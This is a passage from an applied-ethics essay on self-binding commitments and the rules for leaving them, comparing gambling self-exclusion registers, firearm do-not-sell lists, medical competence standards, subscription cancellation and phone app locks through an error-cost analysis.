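In self-exclusion, a gambler asks an operator or a public register to refuse her bets for a period she chooses. Carran (2025), in *Online Self-Exclusion*, describes it as one of the oldest and most common protections for gamblers, and one that almost every jurisdiction with regulated gambling expects operators to offer. It is probably the largest system in which people bind themselves and later ask an institution to release them. Owen's sister knows him well and can spend an evening finding out what state he is in, but a regulator that keeps tens of thousands of people away from gambling has to rely on general rules.

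Suppose Carla, a nurse in Leeds, plays online slots after night shifts. One morning she realizes she has spent the rent and excludes herself for a year. Seven months later she asks to have the exclusion lifted. She may be asking at four in the morning on payday, with the same urge that led her to spend the rent. Or she may have lost interest in slots and want to play online bingo with her mother for a few pounds a week. The British register will refuse both requests, even though the first is a lapse and the second is a change of mind, at least about bingo.

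### Signing up and enforcement

Carla would use GAMSTOP, the British register for online gambling. According to GAMSTOP's *History*, she enters her details, chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, and waits a few minutes while the service verifies her identity. Operators also run their own schemes. *3.5.4*, a code of good practice from the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, advises them to let customers self-exclude without a cooling-off period, after explaining the consequences and having the customer confirm that she understands. Explaining the consequences addresses ignorance, but not the temporary distortions on Feinberg's list, such as the exhaustion and shame Carla may well feel when she signs up.

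Online operators must take part in GAMSTOP to keep their licenses. Biggs reports in *Reminder* that the regulator extended this requirement to more operators on 1 April 2024. Under the Gambling Commission's *3.5.3*, an operator that breaches its self-exclusion duties risks a license review.

Sweden's national register, Spelpaus, works much the same way. A gambler confirms her exclusion with her electronic identity, and it starts at once. The Swedish Gambling Authority's *FAQ* explains that companies must check the register whenever someone tries to open an account or log in, and before they send anyone advertising. The exclusion covers online casinos, betting, bingo and lotteries, as well as registered bets in shops and at racecourses. It doesn't cover scratch cards from a shop or casino games in restaurants. The Swedish Gambling Authority (2023) counted about 99,500 excluded people in October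 2023, twice as many as at the start of 2020. *Swedish gambling regulator updates self-exclusion rules for operators* (Focus Gaming News, 2026) reports a regulation that specifies how companies must carry out their checks from 1 August 2026.

In Massachusetts, a trained agent goes through the application for self-exclusion with the gambler. Under the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 133.00*, she must declare that she is applying freely, knowingly and voluntarily, and that neither a substance nor a health condition is impairing her decision. The agent may not sign if he believes she can't understand what she is agreeing to. If she gambles in a casino anyway, the casino must withhold her winnings, which go to a state fund. To enforce this, casinos have to recognize her. Ontario casinos use facial recognition to identify excluded gamblers, according to the Responsible Gambling Council's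 *Self-Exclusion*.

Swiss casinos ban people at their own request and also against their will, for example people who are heavily in debt or bet too much for their income. Both kinds of ban apply to every casino in the country and to large online lotteries. The Swiss Federal Gaming Board's *Gambling ban* (2026) reports 16,429 new bans in 2025, about 10 percent fewer than in 2024. Gamblers requested 8,021 of them, roughly half, and such requests are still increasing.

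### How people get out

None of these schemes would release Carla on the day she asked, but they differ in what they require of her once she is eligible to leave.

| Scheme | Earliest exit | What she must do | What this tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelpaus, fixed term | 10 days, or 1, 3 or 6 months | Nothing, because the exclusion expires | Patience |
| Spelpaus, open-ended | 12 months | Log in and end it | Patience |
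| GAMSTOP | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | Telephone, or remain excluded for 7 more years | Patience, and voluntariness slightly |
| Massachusetts | 1, 3 or 5 years | Attend a session on risks and budgeting | Patience, and knowledge of the risks |
| Swiss casinos, self-requested ban | 3 months | Prove that her finances are sound and see a specialist | Mainly welfare |
| Massachusetts, lifetime | Never | She has no way out | Nothing |

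A fixed term protects Carla from any urge that passes before the term ends, but its expiry shows very little about her state of mind that day. Automatic expiry doesn't even show that she wants to gamble again, since the exclusion also ends for people who would have liked to keep it. One respondent to a Swedish Gambling Authority survey had gambled away 1.4 million, presumably kronor, on the day a break expired.

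The British schemes avoid this by keeping people excluded until they act. According to GAMSTOP's *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?*, the scheme doesn't contact Carla when her year is up, and her exclusion continues for seven more years unless she ends it. To end it, according to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*, she gets a code from her account and telephones between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. The short call is meant to make sure she is comfortable with her decision. The opening hours may protect her as much as the call does, because an urge that comes at 4 a.m. has to last until 10. For exclusions that online operators run themselves, the Gambling Commission requires a one-day wait after the customer asks, in person or by telephone, to gamble again. Under its rules for betting shops and other premises, exclusions continue for only six months after the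 chosen term.

The British regulator requires operators to check that the customer has considered her decision to gamble again, and to explain the wait. It explicitly does not require them to assess her or judge whether she should. A soft paternalist would recommend something close to this, since a brief inquiry is followed by release. But Carla cannot have this conversation or end her exclusion until her minimum term is over.

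In Massachusetts, a gambler who wants to end her self-exclusion attends a session on the risks of gambling, budgeting and sources of help. She can't fail it, and the commission must approve every completed petition. She may gamble as soon as the session ends. For sports betting, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 233 Sports Wagering VSE* lets her decline the review. The state therefore checks whether she is sober and competent when she gives up gambling, but not when she takes it up again. One would expect the second decision to get the more careful check, because a mistake then can cost her a lot of money in one night.

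Swiss casinos check much more before lifting a ban. Before the current law took effect in 2019, gamblers had to wait a year to apply (Lischer, 2018, *Self-exclusion and imposed exclusion as strategies for reducing harm*). Now someone who requested her own ban can apply after three months. The casino that registered the ban checks her finances, and if these are in order, she sees an addiction specialist. Elezi, Jeannot and colleagues (2025), in *Prévention lors des levées d'exclusion*, interviewed specialists from the seven French- and Italian-speaking cantons about these meetings. In two cantons, the conversation is confidential, and the specialist certifies only that it took place. In the other five, the specialist advises the casino whether to lift the ban. One specialist who gives no advice explained that people might be reluctant to return for treatment to someone who had also assessed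 them for the casino.

The financial check has little to do with voluntariness. Carla would fail it if she were calm, well informed and in debt, while a wealthy man in the middle of a craving might pass. Feinberg would call it hard paternalism to refuse to lift her ban on this ground, unless she had accepted the condition when she asked for the ban. Swiss law applies the same policy to people who never asked for a ban. Casinos imposed 5,221 bans in 2025 because players had not provided enough evidence about their finances.

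The casino also has a conflict of interest, because it makes the final decision and earns money from the people it readmits. Elezi and colleagues found that most of the specialists did not routinely learn what the casino had decided, so they could not easily tell if it ignored their advice. A gambler can challenge a refusal in civil court, but nobody is likely to sue a casino for readmitting a gambler too easily.

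Lifetime bans are meant to rule out release. Massachusetts offers one only to people who have already spent at least six months on the self-exclusion list, so they know something about what they are choosing. Some other states have allowed people to end a lifetime ban. The Responsible Gambling Council's *Best Practices for Self-Exclusion Reinstatement and Renewal* (2016) compared the rules then in force in several American states. New Jersey and Pennsylvania never readmitted people who had chosen a lifetime ban. Illinois let them apply for reinstatement after five years with an affidavit from a licensed gambling counselor, and Louisiana held a hearing after the same period.

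### Deposit limits

Carla could have chosen a deposit limit, a milder option than exclusion that British online operators offer their customers. If she lowers her limit from £200 a month to £50, the change applies at once, but before raising it again the operator must wait 24 hours and then have her confirm that she still wants the increase.

The operator can apply this rule without judging her character or her finances, because the rule relies on the difference in harm between two possible mistakes. If the operator delays an increase that she really wanted, she loses a day of larger bets, but if it delays a reduction, she could lose money that she would never get back. Feinberg's point about irreversible harm supports treating the two requests differently.

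The confirmation matters as much as the wait. If the operator applied the increase automatically after 24 hours, the gambler would get it even if she no longer wanted it. When the operator has to ask again, she can drop the request by doing nothing. The rule works well against an urge that has passed by the next evening, but less well against one that returns at the end of every shift, because she may make the request on one bad night and confirm it on another.

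### Gambling during exclusion and after it

A ban that nobody can lift early may still be easy to get around. In spring 2023, the Swedish Gambling Authority surveyed 607 people who were or had been on the self-exclusion register and found that 41 percent had gambled while excluded. Some had only bought lottery tickets in shops or played privately with friends, which the register doesn't prevent. But most had played online casino games or slots, and the authority estimates that about 37 percent of all respondents had probably used companies without a Swedish license. Among those who had excluded themselves because they had trouble limiting their gambling, or because someone close to them wanted it, 53 percent had gambled in some form while excluded.

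These figures may not be typical, because the authority distributed the survey partly through a gambling helpline and support groups, which would tend to reach people with serious problems. Even so, refusing to release Carla doesn't guarantee that she will stop gambling. She might move to a site that ignores the register and offers her less protection than the one she left.

*Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* (Turner, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened to 235 people after they ended their exclusion from casinos in Ontario. To return, each person had to apply in writing, wait at least 30 days and sign a form at a meeting with casino staff. Partway through the study, the province added a compulsory online tutorial of 20 to 30 minutes about odds, staying in control and getting help. The researchers could therefore compare 131 people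 who returned without the tutorial with 104 who had to take it.

They measured problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire on which a score of 8 or more indicates severe problems. Among the 130 people who answered at least one later survey, average scores changed as follows:

| Period | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 10.5 |
| During exclusion | 5.6 |
| 6 months after return | 7.6 |
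| 12 months after return | 7.1 |

The share of people with severe problems was 66 percent before exclusion and 39 percent a year after they returned. Many people therefore resumed gambling without their problems becoming as severe as before, but a large minority still had severe problems or had developed them again. Over the following year, about a fifth excluded themselves again.

The tutorial made no detectable difference. A year after returning, people who had taken it scored 7.6 on average and people who had not scored 6.7, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But most participants already answered about 80 percent of the knowledge questions correctly when they returned, so ignorance of the odds probably hadn't caused their trouble.

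Turner and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they felt able to control their gambling. At the time of return the average was 68, and the ratings were almost unrelated to how severe their problems had been. Six months later the average had fallen to about 54, and people who felt less in control clearly tended to have worse problems. Asking someone in a release interview whether she feels in control may therefore produce a sincere but uninformative answer, because after a year of being kept out of casinos she has had little opportunity to test her control. It would be more useful to ask again after she has been gambling for a while. Two Swiss cantons require another interview two or three months after a casino lifts a ban it had imposed.

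The fall in scores does not show that exclusion caused the improvement. People tend to exclude themselves when things are at their worst, and many would have improved somewhat without any register. They had also decided to change, and some had run out of money or found treatment. Comparing the two groups in the Ontario study can't separate these causes, since everyone in both had excluded themselves. Researchers would need to compare them with similar gamblers who were equally determined to stop but did not exclude themselves.

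At each follow-up survey, more than half of the original 235 participants did not respond. Those who did had started with more severe problems than those who did not, so they had more room to improve. Participants also described their gambling before exclusion from memory, at a time when they wanted to return. Turner and colleagues conclude that self-exclusion reduced problem gambling, which may be true, but their design can't establish it. The design also can't show whether the 30-day wait helped, because they followed only people who went through with their return. Anyone who decided not to return during the month would count as a success for the wait but would not appear in the results.

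### What excluded people want from a release procedure

In 2015 the Responsible Gambling Council, a Canadian nonprofit, held two group discussions with 17 people who were in treatment for gambling problems and currently excluded. They all thought people shouldn't be able to simply walk back into a casino when their term ended. They preferred a more demanding process, partly because the time it took might lead people to reconsider. They supported a short course and welcomed counseling. Some suggested offering the course before people filled in any forms, in case it changed their minds.

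They were much less willing to let anyone judge them. All questioned the purpose of having a counselor assess whether they were fit to gamble, and all opposed a required affidavit. "I don't want a stamp of approval that I can now gamble," one said. Some disliked the word "mandatory" because it made them feel like criminals. They also wanted the exit requirements printed on the form they signed when they joined, which would answer part of the objection to the Swiss financial check.

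Casino staff whom the council interviewed also opposed the affidavit, because they couldn't see how anyone would prove that a gambler no longer had a problem. They seem right, since a counselor can find out whether Carla is sober, understands the risks and has thought about her decision, but can only guess whether she will still be in control of her gambling next spring.

Seventeen people in treatment in one province cannot represent everyone who self-excludes, and hardly any of them had gone through the process of returning. But evidence from people with more experience of such meetings is also fairly favorable. The council cites a 2008 study by Tremblay and colleagues in which almost 98 percent of participants were quite or very satisfied with a mandatory meeting. Elezi and colleagues cite a study from the canton of Neuchâtel in which gamblers viewed the release interview positively and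 some of them went on to use strategies for limiting their gambling. Satisfaction is weak evidence that a meeting prevents harm, but it suggests that people need not find a check insulting.

At the end of the Canadian discussions, the participants suggested what a person should consider before going back, starting with "What has changed?" and continuing with mental health, finances and relationships. "What has changed?" would be a good first question for Carla. Answering "I just want to play tonight" would suggest a lapse, while explaining why slots no longer interest her and what she and her mother plan to spend on bingo would at least be the kind of answer one would expect after a change of mind.

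### Holding people who have changed their minds

If Carla gives the better answer in her seventh month, GAMSTOP will still refuse her. If she had chosen five years, she might spend most of that time excluded because of a goal she no longer has. A lifetime ban could bind a woman of sixty to a decision she made at twenty-five. No one asks why she wants to leave, so she has no chance to show that her request is voluntary.

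The decision to self-exclude may also have been the hasty one. When the Swedish Gambling Authority asked people who had just excluded themselves how long they had been considering it, 41 percent of the 5,503 who answered said a day or less. A few respondents to its longer survey said they had excluded themselves by mistake. Feinberg would compare how voluntary the two decisions were. A request to lift an exclusion, made after months of calm reflection, could easily be more voluntary than an exclusion chosen the morning after a heavy loss.

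Regulators reply that requests for early release mostly come from people in the state that exclusion is meant to protect them from. The Swedish authority reports that some people ask to be released when their urge to gamble is strong. It can't release them and doesn't want the power to, because it thinks excluded people would then constantly second-guess their decision. The Responsible Gambling Council also opposed early release. It found no evidence that early release helped people who had regained control, and participants in an expert meeting said that the option gave vulnerable people an easy way back to gambling.

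The regulators' point about second-guessing is the more persuasive part of this reply, because it applies even to people who never ask to leave. One of the Canadian participants said that exclusion "took away that decision-making every day". Another had chosen an indefinite ban and was angry to learn that it could end after six months. A Swedish respondent, whose exclusion could end after twelve months, said the temptation to return was always on their mind. If Carla could leave whenever she gave a good enough explanation, she might spend her worst nights trying to think of one. In the longer Swedish survey, half of the respondents wanted more choice about the length of exclusion. Of these, 64 percent wanted longer periods and 27 percent wanted shorter ones.

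There is little evidence about early requests. The authority doesn't say how many it receives or how many people would have repeated their request a week later. It is also more likely to hear from someone with a strong urge than from someone who has calmly lost interest in the subject and is content to wait. We can therefore infer that some early requests are lapses and that officials can't easily tell which, but not that nearly all of them are.

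For terms of up to about a year, that is enough to justify refusing everyone. Carla would miss five months of online bingo if she were refused by mistake, though GAMSTOP doesn't stop her from taking her mother to a bingo hall. If she were released by mistake, she could lose the rent money again. She also chose the length of the term, knowing it would be binding.

The case is weaker for a five-year ban and weaker still for a lifetime ban, because holding someone by mistake does more harm the longer it lasts, while an urge to gamble doesn't last continuously for years. After the first year, a person could apply to leave, talk to someone independent of the gambling industry, and apply again a month later. If she still wanted to leave and could explain what had changed, the register should release her without requiring proof that she was cured. People with lifetime bans could have the same opportunity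 every few years, rarely enough to keep the question out of their daily lives. Parfit's common view is that a person of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to her. This seems a better basis for a public register, which has no interest of its own in keeping her out, than the objection Feinberg might raise, that someone who knowingly gave up her right to return should be held to that decision.

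Regulators could also prevent some of these conflicts by letting people choose what to exclude when they sign up. Spelpaus excludes people from every kind of gambling it covers, but 49 percent of the Swedish respondents wanted to be able to choose particular kinds. With that option, Carla could have given up slots and kept bingo. One respondent who had had problems with online casinos warned against it, because he or she would probably have excluded only those and moved on to another kind of gambling. A register could make full exclusion the default and offer partial exclusion to people who ask for it. Changes could follow the same rule as for deposit limits, so that Carla could add bingo to her exclusion at once but would have to wait to remove it.

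## Firearm do-not-sell lists and whether leaving should need more than joining

Firearm do-not-sell lists let people who fear a suicidal crisis bar themselves in advance from buying a gun. Someone a state wrongly releases from a list may die, whereas Carla could lose the rent money if GAMSTOP released her by mistake.

The laws that create firearm do-not-sell lists are often named after Donna Nathan, a New Orleans woman with bipolar disorder. The Trace (2024) reports that she had been in and out of psychiatric wards for three months when she bought a gun and killed herself in June 2018. Her daughter, Katrina Brees, has since campaigned for the lists with Fredrick Vars, the law professor who came up with the idea. According to *All Sales Final* (Armed with Reason, 2026), five states have passed such a law and a national version is before the US Senate.

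Suppose Dale, who lives in Virginia, has had two severe depressions. While he is well, he puts himself on the state's do-not-sell list. The following November he asks to come off it. He may be suicidal again, in which case his request is a lapse from the goal he had when he signed up. Or he may have been well for a year, feel sure he no longer needs the list, and want to go deer hunting with his brother.

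### Joining and leaving

Under the Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* (2020), Dale joins the do-not-sell list by sending the state police a form and a copy of his photo identification. To leave, he sends another form and another copy, and the police must wait 21 days before removing him. Nobody asks for his reasons at either stage.

Four state laws set up similar procedures with different waiting periods: the Washington State Legislature's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights*, the Utah Code's *Firearm Laws* (2025), the Delaware General Assembly's *Voluntary Firearms Do-Not-Sell Registry Act* and the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Act* (2025).

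| State | How to join | Listed within | Earliest request to leave | Removal after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Court clerk, on paper or online | About a day | 7 days after joining | Within 7 days |
| Utah, 180-day list | Police in person, or through a health care provider | 24 hours | 30 days after joining | After 3 business days |
| Utah, indefinite list | The same | 24 hours | 90 days after joining | After 3 business days |
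| Virginia | State police, by mail or in person | No deadline | Any time | After 21 days |
| Delaware | Police in person | 12 hours | 30 days after joining | After at least 30 days |
| Colorado | Online | 24 hours | Any time | After 30 days |

Colorado's list could not open until the state received $200,000 in gifts, grants and donations for the website. The list was expected to open later in 2026, according to Bearing Arms' *Coloradans Will Soon Be Able to Ban Themselves From Owning Guns* (2026).

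In all five states, officials check only the person's identity. A Utah doctor who submits a patient's form confirms the patient's identity and watches him sign, but does not certify his capacity. A patient who joined this way has to go to the police in person to leave, which is a little harder than joining. Otherwise, joining and leaving require about the same paperwork, and leaving is harder because it takes longer.

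The waits in the last two columns of the table protect people at different times. A minimum stay protects someone who signs up on Monday and regrets it on Thursday, but not someone who asks to leave a year later. If Dale lived in Washington and asked to leave after a year, the state patrol could remove him the same day, because the statute sets only a deadline for removal. In Utah he would wait three business days. Only Virginia, Delaware and Colorado guarantee several weeks between any request and the next chance to buy a gun.

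How much a delay like this can reveal depends on how long suicidal crises last. The Colorado act cites a study in which most survivors of firearm suicide attempts had had suicidal thoughts for less than a day. A three-week wait should outlast many such crises. But Donna Nathan was seriously ill for three months. If she had asked to leave a list like Virginia's at the start of that period, her wait would have ended long before her illness did. None of the statutes requires the person to confirm the request when the wait ends, whereas British gambling operators must get such confirmation before they raise a deposit limit. Dale could therefore apply in despair, recover, forget about the form and still be removed from the list.

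Washington and Colorado come closest to an inquiry, because people who join their lists can name a relative or clinician for officials to notify if they ask to leave. Vars and Ian Ayres, another law professor, argue in Brookings' *How a “no guns” registry could help prevent firearm-related suicides* that a psychiatrist who was notified would have three weeks to contact the patient and find out whether he was in danger. This avoids the main objection to official assessments, since the patient chooses who will ask and nobody can veto his release. It works less well in Washington, where the psychiatrist may get the notice on the day the patient regains the right to buy guns.

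### Who signs up

Few people have joined firearm do-not-sell lists. The Trace found that 132 people in Washington, Utah and Virginia had joined by October 2024 and that 13 of them had since left. Virginia's list had 24 names in August 2022 and 56 in June 2025, or about one adult in 120,000, according to state police figures obtained by Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site.

Many more people say they would join. Vars, Mccullumsmith and colleagues approached 240 psychiatric patients for *Willingness of mentally ill individuals to sign up for a novel proposal*, and 46 percent of the 200 who answered said they would join such a list. *Libertarian Gun Control* (Ayres, 2019) describes an online survey in which more than 40 percent of people who reported a past diagnosis of mental disorder were willing. But saying yes on a survey is easier than joining, and the researchers had just explained the idea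 to people who would probably never have heard of it otherwise. In Washington, people at first had to go to a courthouse to join. After the state let them register online in 2023, a record 13 people did so that year.

According to the Brookings article, survey respondents were 24 percent more likely to register if they could leave the list automatically after a wait than if they had to persuade a judge. The difference was larger among people with a psychiatric diagnosis, who may expect a judge to doubt them. The University of Alabama School of Law's *Study Supports Do Not Sell Voluntary Waiting Period for Gun Sales* reports that the patients in Alabama only slightly preferred a seven-day wait to a hearing. A demanding exit therefore probably deters some people from joining, which leaves them without the list's protection, though it's hard to say how many.

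There is no direct evidence that the lists prevent suicides. The 56 people on Virginia's list are too few to have noticeably changed the state's suicide rate, even if the list saved several of them, so the rise since 1999 that Bearing Arms points out doesn't show that the list failed. The better evidence concerns compulsory waiting periods for all gun buyers. The Brookings article cites an estimate that states with such periods had 51 percent fewer firearm suicides. Those states probably differ from other states in many ways, including gun ownership, so the wait itself is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

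### The argument from unequal errors

The National Rifle Association's main objection, according to Bearing Arms, is that people can join easily but have trouble leaving. The usual defense is the one behind deposit limits, that the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Let *p* be the chance that a request is a lapse, *H* the harm of releasing a lapse, and *D* the cost of holding someone whose mind has changed. The expected cost of releasing is *pH*, and the expected cost of holding is (1 − *p*)*D*. The holder should therefore hold when

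*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *D* / (*H* + *D*).

For a gun purchase, we can measure both losses in days of life. Suppose one in ten people released during a suicidal crisis would attempt suicide with the gun they bought. According to the Colorado act, about 85 percent of such attempts are fatal. If each death takes away 30 years of life, or 10,950 days, *H* is 0.1 × 0.85 × 10,950, which is about 930 days. Waiting 21 days to go hunting is a much smaller loss. If each day of waiting is as bad as losing a tenth of a day of life, *D* is 2.1. The threshold is 2.1 / 932.1, or about 0.2 percent, so Virginia would be right to make everyone wait even if only one request in 400 were a lapse. The one-in-ten and tenth-of-a-day figures are guesses, but if *H* were ten times smaller, the threshold would still be only about 2 percent.

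Suppose a man on a diet has asked his wife to keep him away from dessert, and then asks her for cake at a birthday dinner. A lapse would cause him 2 points of regret, and a refusal in front of the guests would do him 3 points of harm if he really has given up the diet. She should refuse only if she is more than 60 percent sure that he is lapsing. If she thinks the chances are even, she should pass him the cake. Quietly asking whether he is still on the diet might reduce the harm of checking to only 0.1 points. If the question always stopped a lapse, it would be worth asking whenever the chance of a lapse was above about 5 percent. If it stopped only half of lapses, the threshold would be about 9 percent. A brief check can therefore be justified when a refusal is not.

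*H* should include only the harm that holding someone to the commitment prevents. Delaware's and Colorado's lists bar people from buying guns but not from keeping the ones they have, so they do little for someone who already owns a gun. Self-exclusion was limited in the same way for the Swedish gamblers who kept betting while excluded.

*D* grows with the length of the hold. If Dale has changed his mind and each extra day costs him the same, the threshold rises like this:

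| Length of hold | *D* (days) | Hold only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 36.5 | 4% |
| 10 years | 365 | 28% |
| 30 years | 1,095 | 54% |

The diet case reaches that point much faster. If the wife refused dessert for a week because of one request, *D* would be 21 and she would need to be more than 91 percent sure that the request was a lapse.

If the holder applies the rule afresh each time a wait ends, he could keep Dale waiting for the rest of his life. Suppose that after three weeks there is still a 1 percent chance that Dale is in crisis. One percent of 930 is 9.3, and Dale would again lose only about 2.1 by waiting another three weeks, so under the rule the holder should make him wait again. The same could happen at the end of every wait. To avoid this, the holder has to count Dale's total loss over the whole series of waits, or commit himself to a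 limit at the start, as the statutes do.

The same reasoning easily justifies letting people join. If Virginia wrongly admits Dale, perhaps because he signed in a panic that had nothing to do with his illness, he can leave the list in three weeks, but if it wrongly turns him away, he may die. A mistaken entry does more harm when leaving takes longer, so a state that offered a lifetime list would need to examine people carefully before they joined. Pressure to join would also matter more. Ayres and Vars would let landlords and insurers make a waiver a condition of doing business, which would bring in people who had no wish to restrain themselves. Washington forbids anyone to require a waiver in return for a job, benefits or services.

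Leaving a commitment should need a higher standard than joining only when wrongly releasing someone is more dangerous than wrongly binding them. With a ten-day fast, binding is the more dangerous mistake. If a woman asks a friend to hold her to one, the friend should question her carefully before she starts and give her food as soon as she asks for it.

### The same dispute in medicine

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar asymmetry between accepting a treatment and refusing it. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a patient should need more capacity to make a riskier decision, because the standard has to balance her well-being against her self-determination. A feverish patient with pneumonia may need only a rough understanding to accept antibiotics, but a much better one to refuse them.

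Mark Wicclair objected that, under a risk-related standard of competence, a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. This looks incoherent, because she is making one decision and has to understand the same facts either way. Ian Wilks, in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1997), defended the standard and denied that the asymmetry was a real problem. He gave the analogy of an acrobat of middling ability, who may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. A reply, *Continuing the Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1999), maintained that the asymmetry still counted against the standard. The analogy seems to give Wilks doubtful support, because a net makes the acrobat safer without making him better at walking the tightrope.

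Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, thinks much of the dispute comes from conflating different claims. Wilks claims that a patient needs more ability to refuse than to consent. A separate claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that others should test her ability more carefully when she refuses. Nobody claims that refusing reduces her ability. Lawlor's title comes from an Eddie Izzard comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people cake or death. We can give cake to someone who asks for it, but if he asks for death, we should first check that he knows what the word means. In Lawlor's version, he is learning English and has heard that death is less fattening.

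Wilks saw no real difference between testing people less carefully and asking less of them, and compared it to setting an easier exam. But the learner of English didn't understand the question, so he wasn't competent to choose cake either. We accept his answer anyway because a mistake about cake does no harm. *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (Douglas 2022) develops this point into an argument much like the error-cost rule. It distinguishes the true standard of competence, which we don't choose and which may have nothing to do with risk, from the test we use, which we choose knowing that it will pass some people who fall short of the standard and fail some who meet it. Doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for their patients, so wrongly accepting a refusal usually does more harm than wrongly accepting a consent. The test for refusal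 should therefore be harder to pass. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) and *Capacity, autonomy, and risk* also defend risk-related standards as demands for better evidence.

In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum divide competence into a power to change other people's duties, as a patient does when she consents, and a claim against paternalistic interference. They argue that the two depend on different capacities. If so, a person might be competent to consent but not to refuse, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to risk.

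Buchanan and Brock similarly objected that Feinberg's sliding threshold weighs a person's own good against self-determination, which he says comes first. The reply is again that the threshold can be read as a rule about evidence, so that harm counts only while the person's state of mind is in doubt. Under the error-cost rule, when *p* is zero, *pH* is zero however large *H* is, and the holder must release. On a true balancing view, by contrast, a large enough harm could justify overruling someone whose state of mind was not in doubt.

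The fixed limit matters because *p* is never quite zero in practice, so a holder could always point to some remaining doubt and never have to call himself a hard paternalist. Lawlor warns that when a doctor has already settled how competent the patient is and has decided to treat her anyway, asking for her consent is a kind of deception, because only one answer will be accepted. A friend who asks the smoker whether she has given up on quitting, but does not intend to return the packet, deceives her in the same way.

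The medical argument doesn't cover voluntary lapses, which a do-not-sell list also guards against. Douglas is worried about refusals that are not autonomous, while *p* in the error-cost rule is the chance of a lapse, and on Feinberg's account people sometimes lapse quite voluntarily. Virginia therefore can't justify making Dale wait solely by doubt about whether he is choosing voluntarily. It can also rely on his signature, because the form he signed had to state that removal would take at least 21 days. Utah prints the terms above the signature, and Delaware's form must explain how to leave.

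### Subscriptions

Consumer lawmakers, by contrast, have tried to make leaving as easy as joining, because many companies let customers subscribe with one click but make them telephone to cancel. In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule to that effect. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions would have applied, because the commission had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The commission took the first steps toward a new rule in early 2026. A 2010 statute still requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

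Britain put its version into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Sellers will have to let customers leave without unnecessary steps, and online if they signed up online, and will have to send reminders before renewals. The government planned to bring these duties into force in spring 2026 but postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

The error-cost rule explains part of the contrast. Someone who cancels a $15-a-month film service by mistake can rejoin in a minute, so *H* might be $1. Keeping her for an unwanted month costs her $15. To justify holding her, the company would have to be about 94 percent sure that she didn't mean to cancel, and it has no reason to think that.

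The holder's interest also matters, because the rule depends on an honest estimate of *p*. The Virginia police earn nothing by keeping Dale on the list. A film service earns $15 for every month it delays a customer, so it has a motive to overestimate how often departing customers have second thoughts. It can ask questions that look just like a voluntariness check, such as "Are you sure?", "Why are you leaving?" and "Would half price change your mind?" The trade commission originally proposed requiring sellers to get a customer's permission before making such a pitch, but it dropped this from the 2024 rule. Casinos have the opposite interest, since they profit when an excluded gambler returns, so in their case an easy exit deserves suspicion.

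But a holder can also gain from an obstacle that the person wanted. Some people buy a year's gym membership precisely because they expect to want to quit in February. They asked for the obstacle, whereas the film customer asked for films and got the obstacle with them. Dale asked only for the obstacle. A gym could tell the two kinds of customer apart by offering the binding contract alongside a monthly one at the same price. It could also let a member stop paying at once and leave it to a friend, who makes no money from her membership, to ask whether she still wants to exercise.

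## Phone and app locks: what making it harder to unlock does

A phone lock is another obstacle that people ask for, but it blocks something they may want dozens of times a day. Suppose Ines, a law student, has set her phone to close Instagram after 30 minutes a day because it was taking time from her studying. One evening she reaches the limit and taps the icon again. She may be bored with contract law, which would make this a lapse. She may have decided that keeping up with friends abroad is worth an hour a day, which would be a change of mind. Or she may only want to read her sister's message about where to meet tomorrow, which would be an exception, because she still has her goal and reading the message doesn't undermine it.

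A mistake on any one evening does little harm. She loses perhaps twenty minutes if the phone unlocks when it shouldn't, and she may miss her sister if it stays locked when it should open. On Feinberg's sliding threshold, harm this small requires very little voluntariness, so a long check would be out of proportion.

### What each lock could reveal

Designers have tried many rules for letting people back in.

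| Lock | What Ines must do to open Instagram | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore limit" button | Tap it | That she has seen the reminder |
| Pause | Wait a few seconds and confirm | Whether the urge outlasts the wait |
| Stated reason | Pick or type an answer | What she wants, if she is honest |
| Planned time | Say how many minutes she wants | Whether she has a stopping point in mind |
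| Typing task | Copy out a string of digits | How much effort she will make |
| Escalating lockout | Wait longer after each overrun | How long she will put up with waiting |
| No override | She can't open it | Nothing |

*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) gives Apple's Screen Time as an example of the weakest rule and Freedom, a desktop program that blocks websites outright, as one of the strictest. It also describes several research tools that fall between them. LocknType made people type an arbitrary string of digits before they could open a distracting app. TypeOut combined a typing task with an exercise in affirming their values. GoalKeeper locked people out of their phones for longer and longer periods when they exceeded a time goal.

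A typing task measures how badly Ines wants to get in, but not why. She may type thirty digits because she has a strong craving or because her sister is waiting at a station. TypeOut's exercise has the advantage of reminding her what she cares about while she types. Asking for a reason is the only rule in the table that could distinguish these two cases, but it depends on her honesty, and the apps generally let people in whatever they answer.

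None of these rules requires Ines to say whether she still wants the limit. If she has changed her mind, she can end the commitment by changing the locking app's settings or deleting it. Opening Instagram once doesn't end the commitment, so a lock she encounters every evening mostly has to distinguish lapses from exceptions.

### How far locks reduce use

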